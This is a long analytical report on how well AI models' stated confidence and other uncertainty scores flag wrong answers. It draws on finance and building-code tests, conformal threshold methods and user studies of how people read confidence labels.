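### Overconfidence in stated percentages

The closest test to searching a practice's guides comes from finance. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) created a synthetic folder of credit memos, committee minutes and similar documents, with 41 questions that each require several linked look-ups. Models from six companies searched the documents with software tools, answered each question three times and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100. They had only the documents that contained the answer in one condition and the whole folder in the other.

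In the easier condition, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of at least 90%. Its average confidence was 98.5%, and 83% of the answers were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its scores more widely. Sánchez reports the number of answers and the accuracy in each confidence band, so readers can calculate how many right and wrong answers would have been flagged if every answer below 90% had carried a flag.

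| Model and documents | Wrong answers | Flags | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, relevant documents only | 21 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, whole folder | 26 | 5 | 4 | 22 |
| Fable 5, relevant documents only | 13 | 26 | 8 | 5 |
| Fable 5, whole folder | 23 | 37 | 14 | 9 |

The last row leaves out four wrong answers for which Fable 5 gave no number. With the whole folder, the two models were about equally accurate (79% and 78%). But a flag on Fable 5's answers would have caught 61% of the errors with a precision of 38%, while the same flag on GPT-5.6 Sol would have caught 15% of the errors. Fable 5's recall and precision are almost the same as in the 1,000-answer example, but its false-flag rate would have been 24% instead of 10%. A practice that changed models without testing the flag could lose most of its warnings even if accuracy stayed the same.

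Using up its search budget was a better sign that GPT-5.6 Sol's answer was wrong than the confidence percentage it gave. With the whole folder, the model used up its budget on 25 questions and had to answer with what it had found. Flagging those answers would have caught 14 of its 26 errors and wrongly flagged 11 correct answers.

The counts are small, and Sánchez's software marked some right answers wrong because a date or an amount was in an unexpected form, such as $8.4M for $8.4 million. Across the six models that had the whole folder, 72% of wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80 or more, but a provisional regrading lowered that share to about 50%. Some of the missed errors in the table may therefore be right answers.

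Larger studies confirm the overconfidence but also show how much it varies. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, found that stated confidence averaged 88% while accuracy was 79%. The models date from 2025 or earlier and include OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four types of question. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among four options and stating 25% each time. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite,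 a small model from the same generation as one of the two leaders. Its answers clustered near 25% confidence or between 80% and 100%. Small models like this are cheap to run, which makes them tempting for an office tool.

### How the methods compare

No method consistently has the highest AUROC across tests. Tao and colleagues compared several methods on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with short answers. They tested the confidence percentages that models stated, the wording of answers when models were told to hedge if uncertain, and semantic uncertainty, which is based on agreement among repeated answers. The table gives the AUROC for four of the models, all from 2025.

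| Model | Stated percentage | Hedged wording | Semantic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.53 | Not tested |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.49 | 0.82 | Not tested |

Claude Sonnet 4's confidence percentages were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, but its hedges scored among the best in the test. GPT-5 showed the reverse pattern. When GPT-5 was not prompted to hedge, the wording of its answers had an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance. Tao and colleagues found that semantic uncertainty was the best method on average.

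*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested 12 models that process images as well as text. Methods based on repeated answers had the highest AUROC on long replies but needed 6 to 11 times the computation, while stated confidence stayed near chance. But semantic entropy, which also relies on repeated answers, had an AUROC of 0.46 on a second dataset in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, slightly worse than random.

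In software, Rathnasuriya and Yang tried 17 scores on finished programs, including token probabilities, disagreement among samples and a second model as judge. They tested four models on two sets of problems. The best AUROC in each of the eight combinations was between 0.60 and 0.70, but which score achieved it varied. The models are small and old by 2026 standards, so newer ones may do better. Sánchez's confidence bands allow a rough estimate for newer models on documents. If answers in the same band count as ties, the AUROC with the whole folder is about 0.70 for Fable 5 and 0.57 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

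Suppose that, among the 1,000 answers, the scores of right and wrong answers each follow a bell curve with the same spread, and that the practice accepts 90 false flags. A flag with an AUROC of 0.70 would then catch about 29 of the 100 errors. One with an AUROC of 0.60 would catch about 18, and a random flag would catch 10. Catching 60 errors, as in the example, would require an AUROC of about 0.86, higher than any in the table above.

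### Post-training and longer reasoning

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a *base model*. They then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, which is called *post-training*. Earlier research had found that post-training makes models less well calibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average and expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.13. Formatting the questions as a chat raised ECE by almost another 0.03. For the smallest Qwen3 model tested, accuracy rose from 68% to 73%, while ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.24.

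Models are overconfident partly because they assign higher confidence to an answer when it appears as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models identical answers, either as the model's earlier reply or as something the user had written. Their stated confidence averaged 18 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. A tool can reduce overconfidence by presenting its draft answer to the model as if the user had written it and asking how likely it is to be right. If this lowers every score by the same amount, though, it improves the flag no more than Platt scaling does.

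Post-training can also change how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and it sometimes improves it. Rathnasuriya and Yang found that post-training made two code models more confident in their failing programs. For OpenCoder, average confidence in failures rose from 0.87 to 0.92, while the AUROC hardly changed. For DeepSeek-Coder, the AUROC rose from 0.44 to 0.57. The base model had been more confident in its failures than in its successes, and post-training reversed this, though an AUROC of 0.57 is still poor.

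Many recent models are also trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where software can check final answers and reward correct ones. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way improved its reasoning but made it more confident even when it was wrong. Rewarding only correctness does not train the model to report doubt, because a wrong answer gets no reward however confident the model was. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) therefore trains confidence separately. Its method measures confidence by the relative probability of two special tokens and trains that number to match whether the answer was right. It had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods compared on mathematics and code.

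These models often write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the evidence on whether more reasoning improves calibration is mixed. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort. At high effort it was 0.121, but the difference from standard effort was well within the variation between runs. Tao and colleagues also found that GPT-5 was better calibrated with about 1,000 tokens of reasoning than with none, for both percentages and hedges. In the study by Michael and colleagues, reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.04 on one test and ordinary chat models had 0.15, but the two groups differed in more than reasoning.

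By contrast, *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites work by Lacombe and colleagues in which larger reasoning budgets made models more overconfident. Accuracy fell sharply while confidence stayed high. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that may explain this. If a model settles on an answer early, each later step is more likely to support that answer than to challenge it. This support raises the model's confidence without making the answer more likely to be right. The argument assumes that the model never changes its answer, so it applies less well to models that correct themselves.

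*Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that certain phrases in the reasoning raise confidence, and that suppressing them improves calibration. Models can also write that the information is insufficient and still give a confident wrong answer. For a question-answering tool, the GPT-5 results suggest that some reasoning is better than none, but they give little reason to pay for the highest reasoning setting just to get a better flag.

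### Loss of reliability on harder and specialist material

Overconfidence tends to grow with difficulty. Psychologists described this *hard-easy effect* in people in the 1970s, and Michael and colleagues found it in language models. They asked models to guess the age at which a person of a given sex who had reached a given age would die, and to state the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. Official life tables gave the true probability. On the hardest questions, which required a guess within one year, the average stated confidence was 34% and the true probability was under 10%. On easy questions the models were underconfident. In ordinary tests, models were similarly overconfident on logic problems from the American law school admission test and underconfident on science trivia.

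The usual explanation is that confidence falls as questions get harder, but not by enough. Sánchez's finance questions show an extreme case. Given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered every question that needed two linked look-ups and 67% of those that needed five, but its confidence was at least 90 throughout.

Direct evidence from specialist fields is thinner. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite a benchmark of clinical questions by Testoni and Calixto as evidence that calibration varies widely between domains. The clearest example of a flag that stops working comes from software. When Rathnasuriya and Yang accepted only the most confident tenth of CodeLlama's solutions to introductory problems, accuracy rose from 46% to 66%. On BigCodeBench, a set of more complex tasks that use 139 code libraries, the model solved 6.5% of the tasks overall, but none of the most confident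 quarter of its solutions worked. Its average confidence was higher for failing programs than for working ones. A tool that flagged all but the most confident quarter would have flagged every working program and left only failing ones unflagged.

### Setting a threshold from costs

A practice can choose a threshold by comparing the cost of a check with the cost of a missed error. Suppose a check takes ten minutes, every flag leads to a check, and every check of a wrong answer finds the error. The total cost is then

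flags × cost of a check + missed errors × cost of a missed error.

The table applies this to the 1,000 answers and adds the option of checking all of them. The figures are total hours of work.

| Cost of one missed error | Lower threshold | Original threshold | Higher threshold | Check everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 78 | **65** | 82 | 167 |
| 5 hours | 358 | 225 | **142** | 167 |
| 16 hours | 1,128 | 665 | 307 | **167** |

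If a missed error means an hour of redrawing, the original threshold takes the least time overall. If it means five hours, the higher threshold does. Above about six hours and 40 minutes, or 40 times as long as a check takes, the practice saves the most time by checking every answer. A mistake about fire safety can easily have worse consequences than that, so for such questions an architect can use flags to decide what to check first but still needs to check the rest.

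If the score is well calibrated, the practice can also set the threshold without a table of trial results. Checking an answer is worthwhile when

chance that it is wrong × cost of a missed error > cost of a check.

If a check takes ten minutes and an error wastes an hour, checking is worthwhile only when the chance of error exceeds 10/60, so the tool should flag answers with confidence below 0.83. If an error wastes five hours, the threshold rises to 0.97. If checks find only half of the errors, each check is worth half as much, so the chance of error needed to justify it doubles.

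This shortcut fails when scores are overconfident. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was 98.5%, above even the 0.97 threshold, but 17% of the answers in that average were wrong. Choosing the threshold on marked answers avoids the problem because it relies on counts of actual errors, not on the percentages. Ravuri recommends this approach for the retrieval-confidence layer, weighing the share of outputs sent for review against the share of errors that escape review. The small pilot reported neither figure.

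The practice needs to mark enough answers for the counts to be reliable. If it marks 300 and finds 30 wrong, a flag that catches 18 of them has a measured recall of 60%, but the true recall could plausibly be from 42% to 75%. Rathnasuriya and Yang also advise developers not to reuse a threshold with a different model or type of work, and to retest it after every model update.

### What conformal methods guarantee

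*Conformal* methods use answers already marked right or wrong to set a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. They often output a set of possible answers that has a chosen probability, such as 90%, of including the right one. A tool might reply "mineral wool or phenolic foam" when it can't narrow the choice to one and keep that probability. The same idea can produce a flag that catches at least 90% of errors.

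To build such a flag, a developer collects the wrong answers from a marked *calibration set*. Suppose there are 99. The developer sorts their confidence scores from lowest to highest and has the tool flag any answer that scores at or below the 90th. If the tool then gives another wrong answer to the same kind of question, its score is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions among the 99 scores. The tool flags it in 90 of those positions. In general, with n wrong answers and a target probability of 1 − α for flagging a new one, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

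The guarantee covers only how many errors the tool catches, so it holds no matter how bad the score is. A useless score would reach the 90% target by also flagging about 90% of the right answers. In the 1,000-answer example, the tool could have to flag as many as 600 answers to catch 90 errors.

The 90% recall is also an average. With only 99 wrong answers to set the threshold, the actual recall will usually be between about 84% and 95%, depending on which errors were in the set. A tool with a 10% error rate would have to answer about 1,000 questions to produce 99 wrong answers. The flag may also work much better for some topics than others. It could catch 95% of errors about insulation and only 50% of errors about fire safety, and still reach 90% overall if one error in nine concerned fire safety and the rest concerned insulation.

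The argument depends on the new wrong answers being like the old ones. Statisticians call this condition *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change their probabilities. Suppose a practice sets its threshold with questions about offices and then wins a hospital commission. If the tool is more confident in its mistakes about hospitals, their scores will tend to fall above the threshold, and the tool may flag far fewer than 90% of them. CodeLlama's confidence changed in this way between the introductory problems and BigCodeBench. A new edition of the guides or an update to the language model can have the same effect.

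Some conformal methods give more weight to marked answers whose questions most resemble the new ones. This helps if the mix of topics has changed and the developer can estimate how, but it can't help with hospital questions if the calibration set has none. The screen will look the same after such a change, so the practice would have to check a random sample of unflagged answers from time to time. At the original threshold in the 1,000-answer example, a sample of 100 should contain about five errors. If it contains 15, the threshold is probably out of date.

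## Errors in building-code answers that a confidence score can miss

A question-answering tool can quote a building code word for word and still give an architect the wrong rule. The right rule depends on the building's location, the edition of the code that covers the project and how the building will be used, and a short question often leaves out all three.

Many US states and cities base their codes on the International Building Code (IBC), a model code that becomes law only where a government adopts it. A new edition comes out every three years, according to the preface to the International Code Council's *2018 International Building Code* (2018). Governments adopt the editions at different times and change parts of them. *When is a room required to have more than one exit* (2020), from the door-hardware website iDigHardware, begins by warning that the answer depends on the code adopted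 locally.

### The same office under two editions

Suppose an architect asks whether a 6,000 sq ft office (about 560 m²) can have a single exit. The architect first needs the *occupant load*, the number of people the code assumes for the space. To calculate it, the architect divides the floor area by a factor from a table. For offices, the area is *gross*, so it includes corridors, closets and bathrooms.

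The Washington State Legislature's *WAC 51-50-1004* (2020) has an old and a new version of the table in one file. The factor for business areas was 100 sq ft per person until 1 July 2020 and 150 from then on:

6,000 ÷ 100 = 60 people

6,000 ÷ 150 = 40 people

A table in the Washington State Legislature's *WAC 51-50-1006* limits business spaces with only one exit to 49 people. The office therefore needs two exits with the old factor but may need only one with the new factor.

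The figure of 150 sq ft per person comes from the 2018 IBC and appears in the copy of that edition on the City of Maricopa, Arizona, website. In the Houston Permitting Center's *IBC Occupant Load Factors* (December 2023), the consultancy Jensen Hughes explains that Houston was only then adopting the change. Jensen Hughes traces the old factor to a 1935 study and reports that studies from 1966 to 1992 found between 150 and 278 sq ft per person. So in 2022, the same office had a calculated occupant load of 40 people in Washington and 60 in Houston.

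If a tool uses the old factor for a project under the new code, the architect may add an exit that the code does not require, which wastes money and floor space. Using the new factor for a Houston project from 2022 is more serious, because the architect may draw one exit where the law required two. Either mistake can also affect other parts of the design. Training slides for the International Code Council's *2021 IBC Means of Egress* (2023) list fire protection and the number of plumbing fixtures among the requirements that depend on occupant load.

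### Project facts missing from the question

Even under the right edition of the code, an office with 40 people may need more than one exit. The table below uses the later factor and the same floor area but changes other facts about the office. The limits come from Washington's code, except for the call centre minimum, which comes from Houston's.

| The office | Figure and limit | Exits needed |
|---|---|---|
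| Suite on a shared floor, with sprinklers and a path of no more than 100 ft | 40 people, limit 49 | 1 |
| Rectangular suite without sprinklers | Path of at least 77 ft, limit 75 ft | 2 |
| Whole second storey (one floor above ground level) | 40 people, limit 29 | 2 |
| Call centre | At least 120 people, limit 49 | 2 |

The path in the first two rows is the *common path of egress travel*, the distance people must walk before they have a choice of two separate exits. With only one door, it is at least the distance from the farthest corner to that door. A rectangular office of this size with one door can't meet the 75 ft limit that applies without sprinklers. Even in the best plan, about 110 by 55 ft with the door in the middle of a long wall, the far corners are √6,000, or about 77.5 ft, from the door in a straight line. An answer that allows one exit because the office holds 40 people would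 therefore be wrong for any rectangular 6,000 sq ft office without sprinklers, even though the head count is correct. With sprinklers the limit is 100 ft, and the answer depends on how people have to walk around the desks.

The call centre comes under *concentrated business use*, which covers offices where people sit unusually close together. The architect counts the actual occupants but must assume at least one per 50 sq ft. Local officials may apply this category more widely than its examples suggest. Michael Schirmer reported on an online building-code forum that cities around Plano, Texas, counted cubicles this way whatever the office was for. This is one person's account, but such a practice would change the count even though the code's text stayed the same. An exception in the 2018 edition also lets the building official accept the actual number of occupants when it is lower than the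 calculated load.

### Amendments, cross-references and tables

Local amendments can remove a rule. Washington's chapter on exits lists one section number with only a note that the state has not adopted that section. A tool that searches only the model code could accurately quote the unadopted section to an architect in Seattle. The Florida Building Commission reviewed the 2018 changes to the exit rules one at a time and recorded whether each met a need specific to Florida, so knowing which edition Florida started from is not enough to know what its code requires. Responsibility for enforcing a code can also be divided among many authorities. In *Enhancing regulatory compliance in AEC industry via LLM-powered decision frameworks* (2026), Al Nama, Mahmud and Al Madhoob describe a building permit code in Bahrain with 17 chapters and 17 enforcing authorities.

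Cross-references can cause errors when a tool retrieves only one of the linked passages. In the 2018 table, the entry for concentrated business use refers the reader to Section 1004.8 instead of giving a number. If that section is in a different chunk and the search misses it, the model has no factor for the call centre and may use the 150 printed nearby. New editions also renumber tables. The occupant-load table was 1004.1.2 in Washington's old version and is 1004.5 in the new one. An older table from the International Code Council with the same 49- and 29-person limits for office storeys is numbered 1021.2(2), while Washington's is 1006.3.3(2). A table number that is correct for one edition may therefore not exist in another, though an outdated number can at least alert an architect who recognises it.

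Software can also easily damage tables when it extracts their text. In the Washington file, the new table's effective date is on page 2, but the row for business areas is on page 3. Software that makes one chunk per page would separate the 150 in that row from its date. The certification date at the foot of the pages is the same for both versions, so it can't be used to tell them apart. In the text extracted from Houston's memo, the factor for business areas reads "400150 gross", probably because the memo crosses out the old 100 and prints 150 beside it.

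Other rules have no number to extract. In a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Torino, *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Building Code Navigation*, Niu notes that words such as "adequate" and "reasonable" take expertise to apply. A tool can find the right clause and still have little basis for deciding whether a design satisfies it.

### Which signals would catch the wrong edition

In the more dangerous mistake, an architect in Houston asks about the office in 2022, and the tool, whose collection contains only the 2018 IBC, answers that the office holds 40 people and can have one exit. The evaluations described below do not test which confidence scores would catch this mistake, so the following is an inference from how the scores work.

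Most confidence scores would probably miss this error. The model copies 150 from the passage, so the token probabilities should be high. Repeated answers would all use the same table and would probably agree. A check that the passage supports the answer would pass, because the factor is in the cited passage. Similarity between the question and the passage would also be high, and it could hardly distinguish the editions, since Washington's old and new tables differ in only a few of their several dozen rows. The model's stated confidence is unlikely to do much better. The exit question takes about half a dozen linked look-ups (edition, factor, limit, storey, sprinklers and path), and in Sánchez's finance test GPT-5.6 Sol stayed confident on questions with nearly as many.

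A test for sufficient context has a better chance of catching the error, but only if the architect mentions Houston and the date. A careful judge model should then detect that nothing in the passage connects it to Houston's law. If the question mentions only the floor area, the table is enough for a plausible answer and the test passes. A second model might also flag the wrong answer if it had learned Houston's rule in training. But a judge that had mainly learned the newer factor could just as easily flag a correct answer of 60.

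The result changes if the collection contains both editions and the search returns both tables. Repeated answers may then split between 40 and 60, which raises their semantic entropy. The passages also contradict each other, so they fail the sufficiency test unless something in them shows which table applies. Either signal could produce a flag. Deleting old editions removes the contradiction that could trigger the flag, and in this example it would also have removed the correct table.

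A classifier trained on the practice's own marked answers might learn that answers are often wrong when the question doesn't give a location, but only if the person marking them checks which edition of the code applies. Someone who only compares each answer with its cited table would mark "40 people" as right. The classifier would then learn to score such answers as reliable, and any threshold set using the same marks would appear to catch more errors than it does.

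The most direct safeguard, which needs no confidence score, is for software to store the place and edition with each chunk and compare them with those of the project. UpCodes advertises that its Copilot stores a project's jurisdiction, code year, and building type and size. If those details are right, a mismatch is easy to detect. If someone enters the wrong year, every later answer may use the wrong edition, so the architect still has to confirm it. Storing the edition would not supply other missing facts, such as the storey, and Goloburda and colleagues found that models rarely prompt users for them.

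### What tests on building codes have measured

Most published tests specify the place and code edition in advance, so the mistake in the office example can't occur. These tests measure how often models are right, but they provide little evidence about whether a wrong answer would be flagged.

The most detailed results come from *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of 12 models on 400 multiple-choice and 100 open questions about Hong Kong's fire safety code. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and two architects and a fire engineer corrected them. When the prompt named Hong Kong, multiple-choice accuracy ranged from 66% for a small DeepSeek model to 90% for Grok-4, which could search the web.

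The researchers then repeated the multiple-choice test without naming Hong Kong. They ran two of the models both with and without extended reasoning, making 14 sets of results. Accuracy fell in 12 of them, and the average change across all 14 was a drop of about 2.5 percentage points. Grok-4's accuracy fell the most, to 84%. These losses may understate the problem in an office, because the test's answer options include the Hong Kong answer, while an architect typing a question doesn't give the model any options.

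Open questions were harder. Local architects and fire engineers rated answers from four models, one of them in two modes. Average scores ran from 57 to 66 out of 100 for accuracy and from 67 to 79 for clarity. All five sets of answers scored higher for clarity than for accuracy, so clear writing was a poor sign of a correct answer. The accuracy scores include partial credit, so they are not percentages of right answers. An answer that cited a real but irrelevant clause received 80 points, one with invented content received 30, and one that showed a fundamental misunderstanding received 0. An answer that accurately quoted the wrong edition of the code might have lost only 20 points, depending on how the rater classified it.

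Qiu and colleagues discarded 32 of the 100 open questions because the experts' ratings were too far apart. They add that even the government department responsible for buildings may interpret the same provision in different ways. It is hard to say whether a flag on such a question is right or wrong, because the experts do not agree on the answer. The study did not measure the models' confidence.

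The same researchers cite AECBench, a 2026 benchmark by Liang and colleagues that tests models' knowledge of architecture, engineering and construction at several levels. It is broader than a test of code answers, and the researchers mention it briefly, without referring to confidence.

In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models and Evaluating Retrieval Methods*, Aqib, Hamza and colleagues (2025) compared six methods of searching Canada's national building code. They prepared 1,436 sets of a question, an answer and the relevant passage for the comparison, with each method returning its best 1, 3, 5 and 10 passages. Elasticsearch, which ranks passages by the words they share with the question, did best, ahead of methods that compare embeddings. Building codes use fixed terms, which may give word matching an advantage.

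The comparison is weaker evidence of correctness than its size suggests. The researchers judged the retrieved passages using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, not a confidence score. Two versions of the occupant-load table would score as almost identical. In Hong Kong, neither BERTScore nor the three other automatic measures tested correlated significantly with the experts' ratings of accuracy.

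Aqib and colleagues also *fine-tuned* several language models (trained them further) on examples from the Canadian code, and found that this could make their answers more relevant. But fine-tuning may also make low-confidence flags less useful. In *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems* (2026), Shi, Dang and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that fine-tuning on example answers teaches a model to always answer instead of expressing uncertainty.

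The prototype in Niu's thesis searched about 2,400 articles from eight Chinese building standards, along with 168 samples of experts' knowledge. On 30 questions, its hallucination rate was 3%, compared with 23% for ChatGPT-4o. If each answer counted once, that would be one hallucinated answer compared with seven. The thesis also reports 94% citation accuracy. Neither measure is a confidence score, and an accurate citation can still lead to a superseded rule.

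### Roof permits and the "requires review" label

The study closest to a test of flags looked at roofs in Florida. Nawari and Lawal (2026), in *An Agentic AI System for Roof Design Compliance*, gave four models 15 roof designs and had them judge four aspects of each, such as framing and roof covering. A licensed architect and a structural engineer had independently labelled the 60 items, marking 15 as compliant and 45 as requiring review. The label "requires review" works much like a low-confidence flag, since it sends an item to a person. The counts below are calculated from the rates in the study.

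| Model | Items needing review that it sent to review (of 45) | Compliant items that it sent to review (of 15) | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45 | 0 | 97% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 45 | 2 | 96.7% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 0 | 91.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 45 | 13 | 78.3% |

GPT-5.4's accuracy is below 100% because the score also covers the written explanation and code citations. A program that sent every item to review would have scored 75%, and GPT-4.1 nano did little more than that. GPT-5's pattern was the most worrying because it passed five items that a person should have examined, all about sheathing, the boards under the roof covering.

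The researchers instructed the models not to assume compliance when information was missing, and to name the information they needed. This kind of instruction addresses the missing storey or sprinkler information in the office example more directly than a probability does. It would not reveal a wrong edition, because the study used the 2023 Florida code throughout. The results included no numerical confidence score.

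Nawari and Lawal's evidence is too limited to support their conclusion that the two best models are reliable enough for people to act on their outputs with only spot checks. The experts labelled none of the 60 items non-compliant, so the test did not show whether a model would recognise a violation. The researchers also ran separate tests of the software that reads the drawings and the models that judge compliance, but errors in reading a drawing could cause a model to judge compliance wrongly.

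### The UpCodes comparison

The best-known accuracy figure for a commercial building-code assistant comes from its maker. In October 2025, UpCodes (2025) put 43 questions to its own Copilot, ChatGPT-5, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. A building-code expert gave each answer 1 point if it was correct and complete, 0.5 if it was partly correct and 0 if it was wrong. UpCodes Copilot scored 93%, or 40 of 43 points. The company reports that this was more than double the next-best score and 57 percentage points above the average of the other three, which puts that average at about 36%.

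The report carries UpCodes' name and describes the benchmark as the company's, although the company's product page calls the study "independent". The reviewer also knew which tool had written each answer, which could have affected the marks for partly correct ones. The product page also describes the 57-point difference as "57% more accurate", although 93 is about two and a half times 36.

The questions included local city codes and historical codes, so the test came closer than most to the problem of differing code editions. But it had only 43 questions across ten categories, three of which had just two questions each. If 40 of the 43 answers are counted as right, the true accuracy on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 98%.

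UpCodes did not report any measure of confidence. Its Copilot lost only three points, so between three and six answers were wrong or incomplete. That is too few errors to measure how reliably a flag would catch them, even if the company had recorded a confidence score for every answer.

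## What readers take a flag to mean

An architect who sees "85% confidence" beside a recommended fire door could take it as the chance that the door is right, or as a sign that the software has already checked the regulations. The second reading removes the reason to open the source. Researchers have studied how people interpret these flags mainly with members of the public and office staff, using questions about medicine, gardening, trivia and biography, so any conclusion about architects is an inference.

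### Several meanings of "confidence"

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight regular users of AI in the United States. They showed each person mock-ups of a chatbot discussing a medicine's side effects, with a high-confidence mark on one reply and a low-confidence mark on the next. All eight wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the chance the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One participant thought high confidence meant that the system had double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several people switched between meanings during the interview.

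Suppose an architect gets an answer about a flat roof that contains 20 statements and has a score of 85%. If the score is the chance that the whole answer is right, the answer may contain no errors. If it is the share of statements that are accurate, three of the 20 are wrong and the architect should look for them. If it means that the software has checked the answer, the architect doesn't need to. Only the first reading fits a calibrated score for a whole answer.

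Most of the eight interviewees, who were 16 to 29 years old, preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because numbers seemed more exact. Some found percentages vague because nothing on the screen explained where they came from. Eight interviews are too few to show how common each reading is.

Expressing doubt in words causes a similar problem. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) notes that people agree fairly well on what "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" mean as numbers. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses a meta-analysis of 35 such expressions to match a model's hedges to its confidence. A shared scale could settle how much doubt a phrase expresses, but not what the doubt is about.

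Readers also come up with their own explanations for a flag. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 186 people who had seen hedged answers from a fictional AI search engine why it expressed uncertainty. Of these, 102 thought the system had been unable to answer the question, for example because it had found nothing or found conflicting sources. Ten attributed the uncertainty to the difficulty of the question. Only five took the hedge as encouragement to check. A few thought it was meant to avoid liability or comply with a restriction on medical advice, which would make it no more informative than a notice shown with every answer.

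The flag's wording affected these explanations. Among people who saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but...", 20.7% blamed the limits of the system, compared with 7.4% of those who saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but...". The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question (51.5% against 41.3%). An architect who blames the software might read the clause in the building code, while one who thinks the code itself is unclear might call the building control officer.

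### Belief without a flag, and with matched wording

When a tool shows no confidence level, readers have to judge from the answer itself. Participants in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and said that its explanations, its sources and any inconsistencies influenced how much they relied on it. In nine of the 13 cases where ChatGPT's first response was wrong, the participant's final answer agreed with it.

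In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well a model's answers convey its confidence to readers. Their 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers also calculated each model's confidence from its token probabilities but did not show it to the participants.

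The models' confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and 0.78 for GPT-4o. The readers' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than chance. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the *discrimination gap*. Readers also overestimated how often the models were right, and their estimates were less well calibrated than the models' scores, a difference called the *calibration gap*. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the answers. The researchers chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Readers might overestimate a more accurate tool less.

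In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in three lengths. Readers' confidence fell with each step down in stated certainty. It rose with length, although longer explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones (the AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement of the answer and its uncertainty). A long answer may therefore weaken the effect of a hedge at its start.

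The wording in this experiment was unrelated to the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of matched wording by keeping only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" on a low-confidence answer, and both gaps narrowed. UC Irvine's public account (2025) describes the wording as linked to the model's confidence, but the participants never used a system that worked that way. People who used one might learn to take its hedges more seriously, or might stop noticing them.

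On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose an answer themselves, and 82% of their choices agreed with the model's. Their accuracy did not improve when the wording matched the model's confidence. They could recognise more of the doubtful answers but didn't know enough to replace them. An architect with the design guides to hand is better able to replace them, provided that the right guide is among them.

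### "I'm not sure, but..."

The answers that Kim and colleagues showed came from a larger experiment with 404 people. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw answers from the fictional search engine, four of them right and four wrong. In two of those groups, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, either first-person or impersonal.

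Participants' final answers agreed with the AI's 80.9% of the time in the group that saw no hedges, 77.6% with impersonal hedges and 74.8% with first-person hedges. The answers of people who never saw the AI's answers matched them 58.4% of the time. Only the first-person hedges lowered agreement by a statistically significant amount. The difference between the two wordings was not significant, so the evidence that "I'm not sure" lowers agreement more than "It's not clear" is weak.

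It looks weaker still when hedged answers are compared with unhedged ones within each group. Impersonal hedges significantly lowered agreement, from 84.7% to 70.9%, while the drop with first-person hedges, from 79.5% to 73.4%, was not significant. The table gives separate rates for right and wrong answers, calculated from an exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues.

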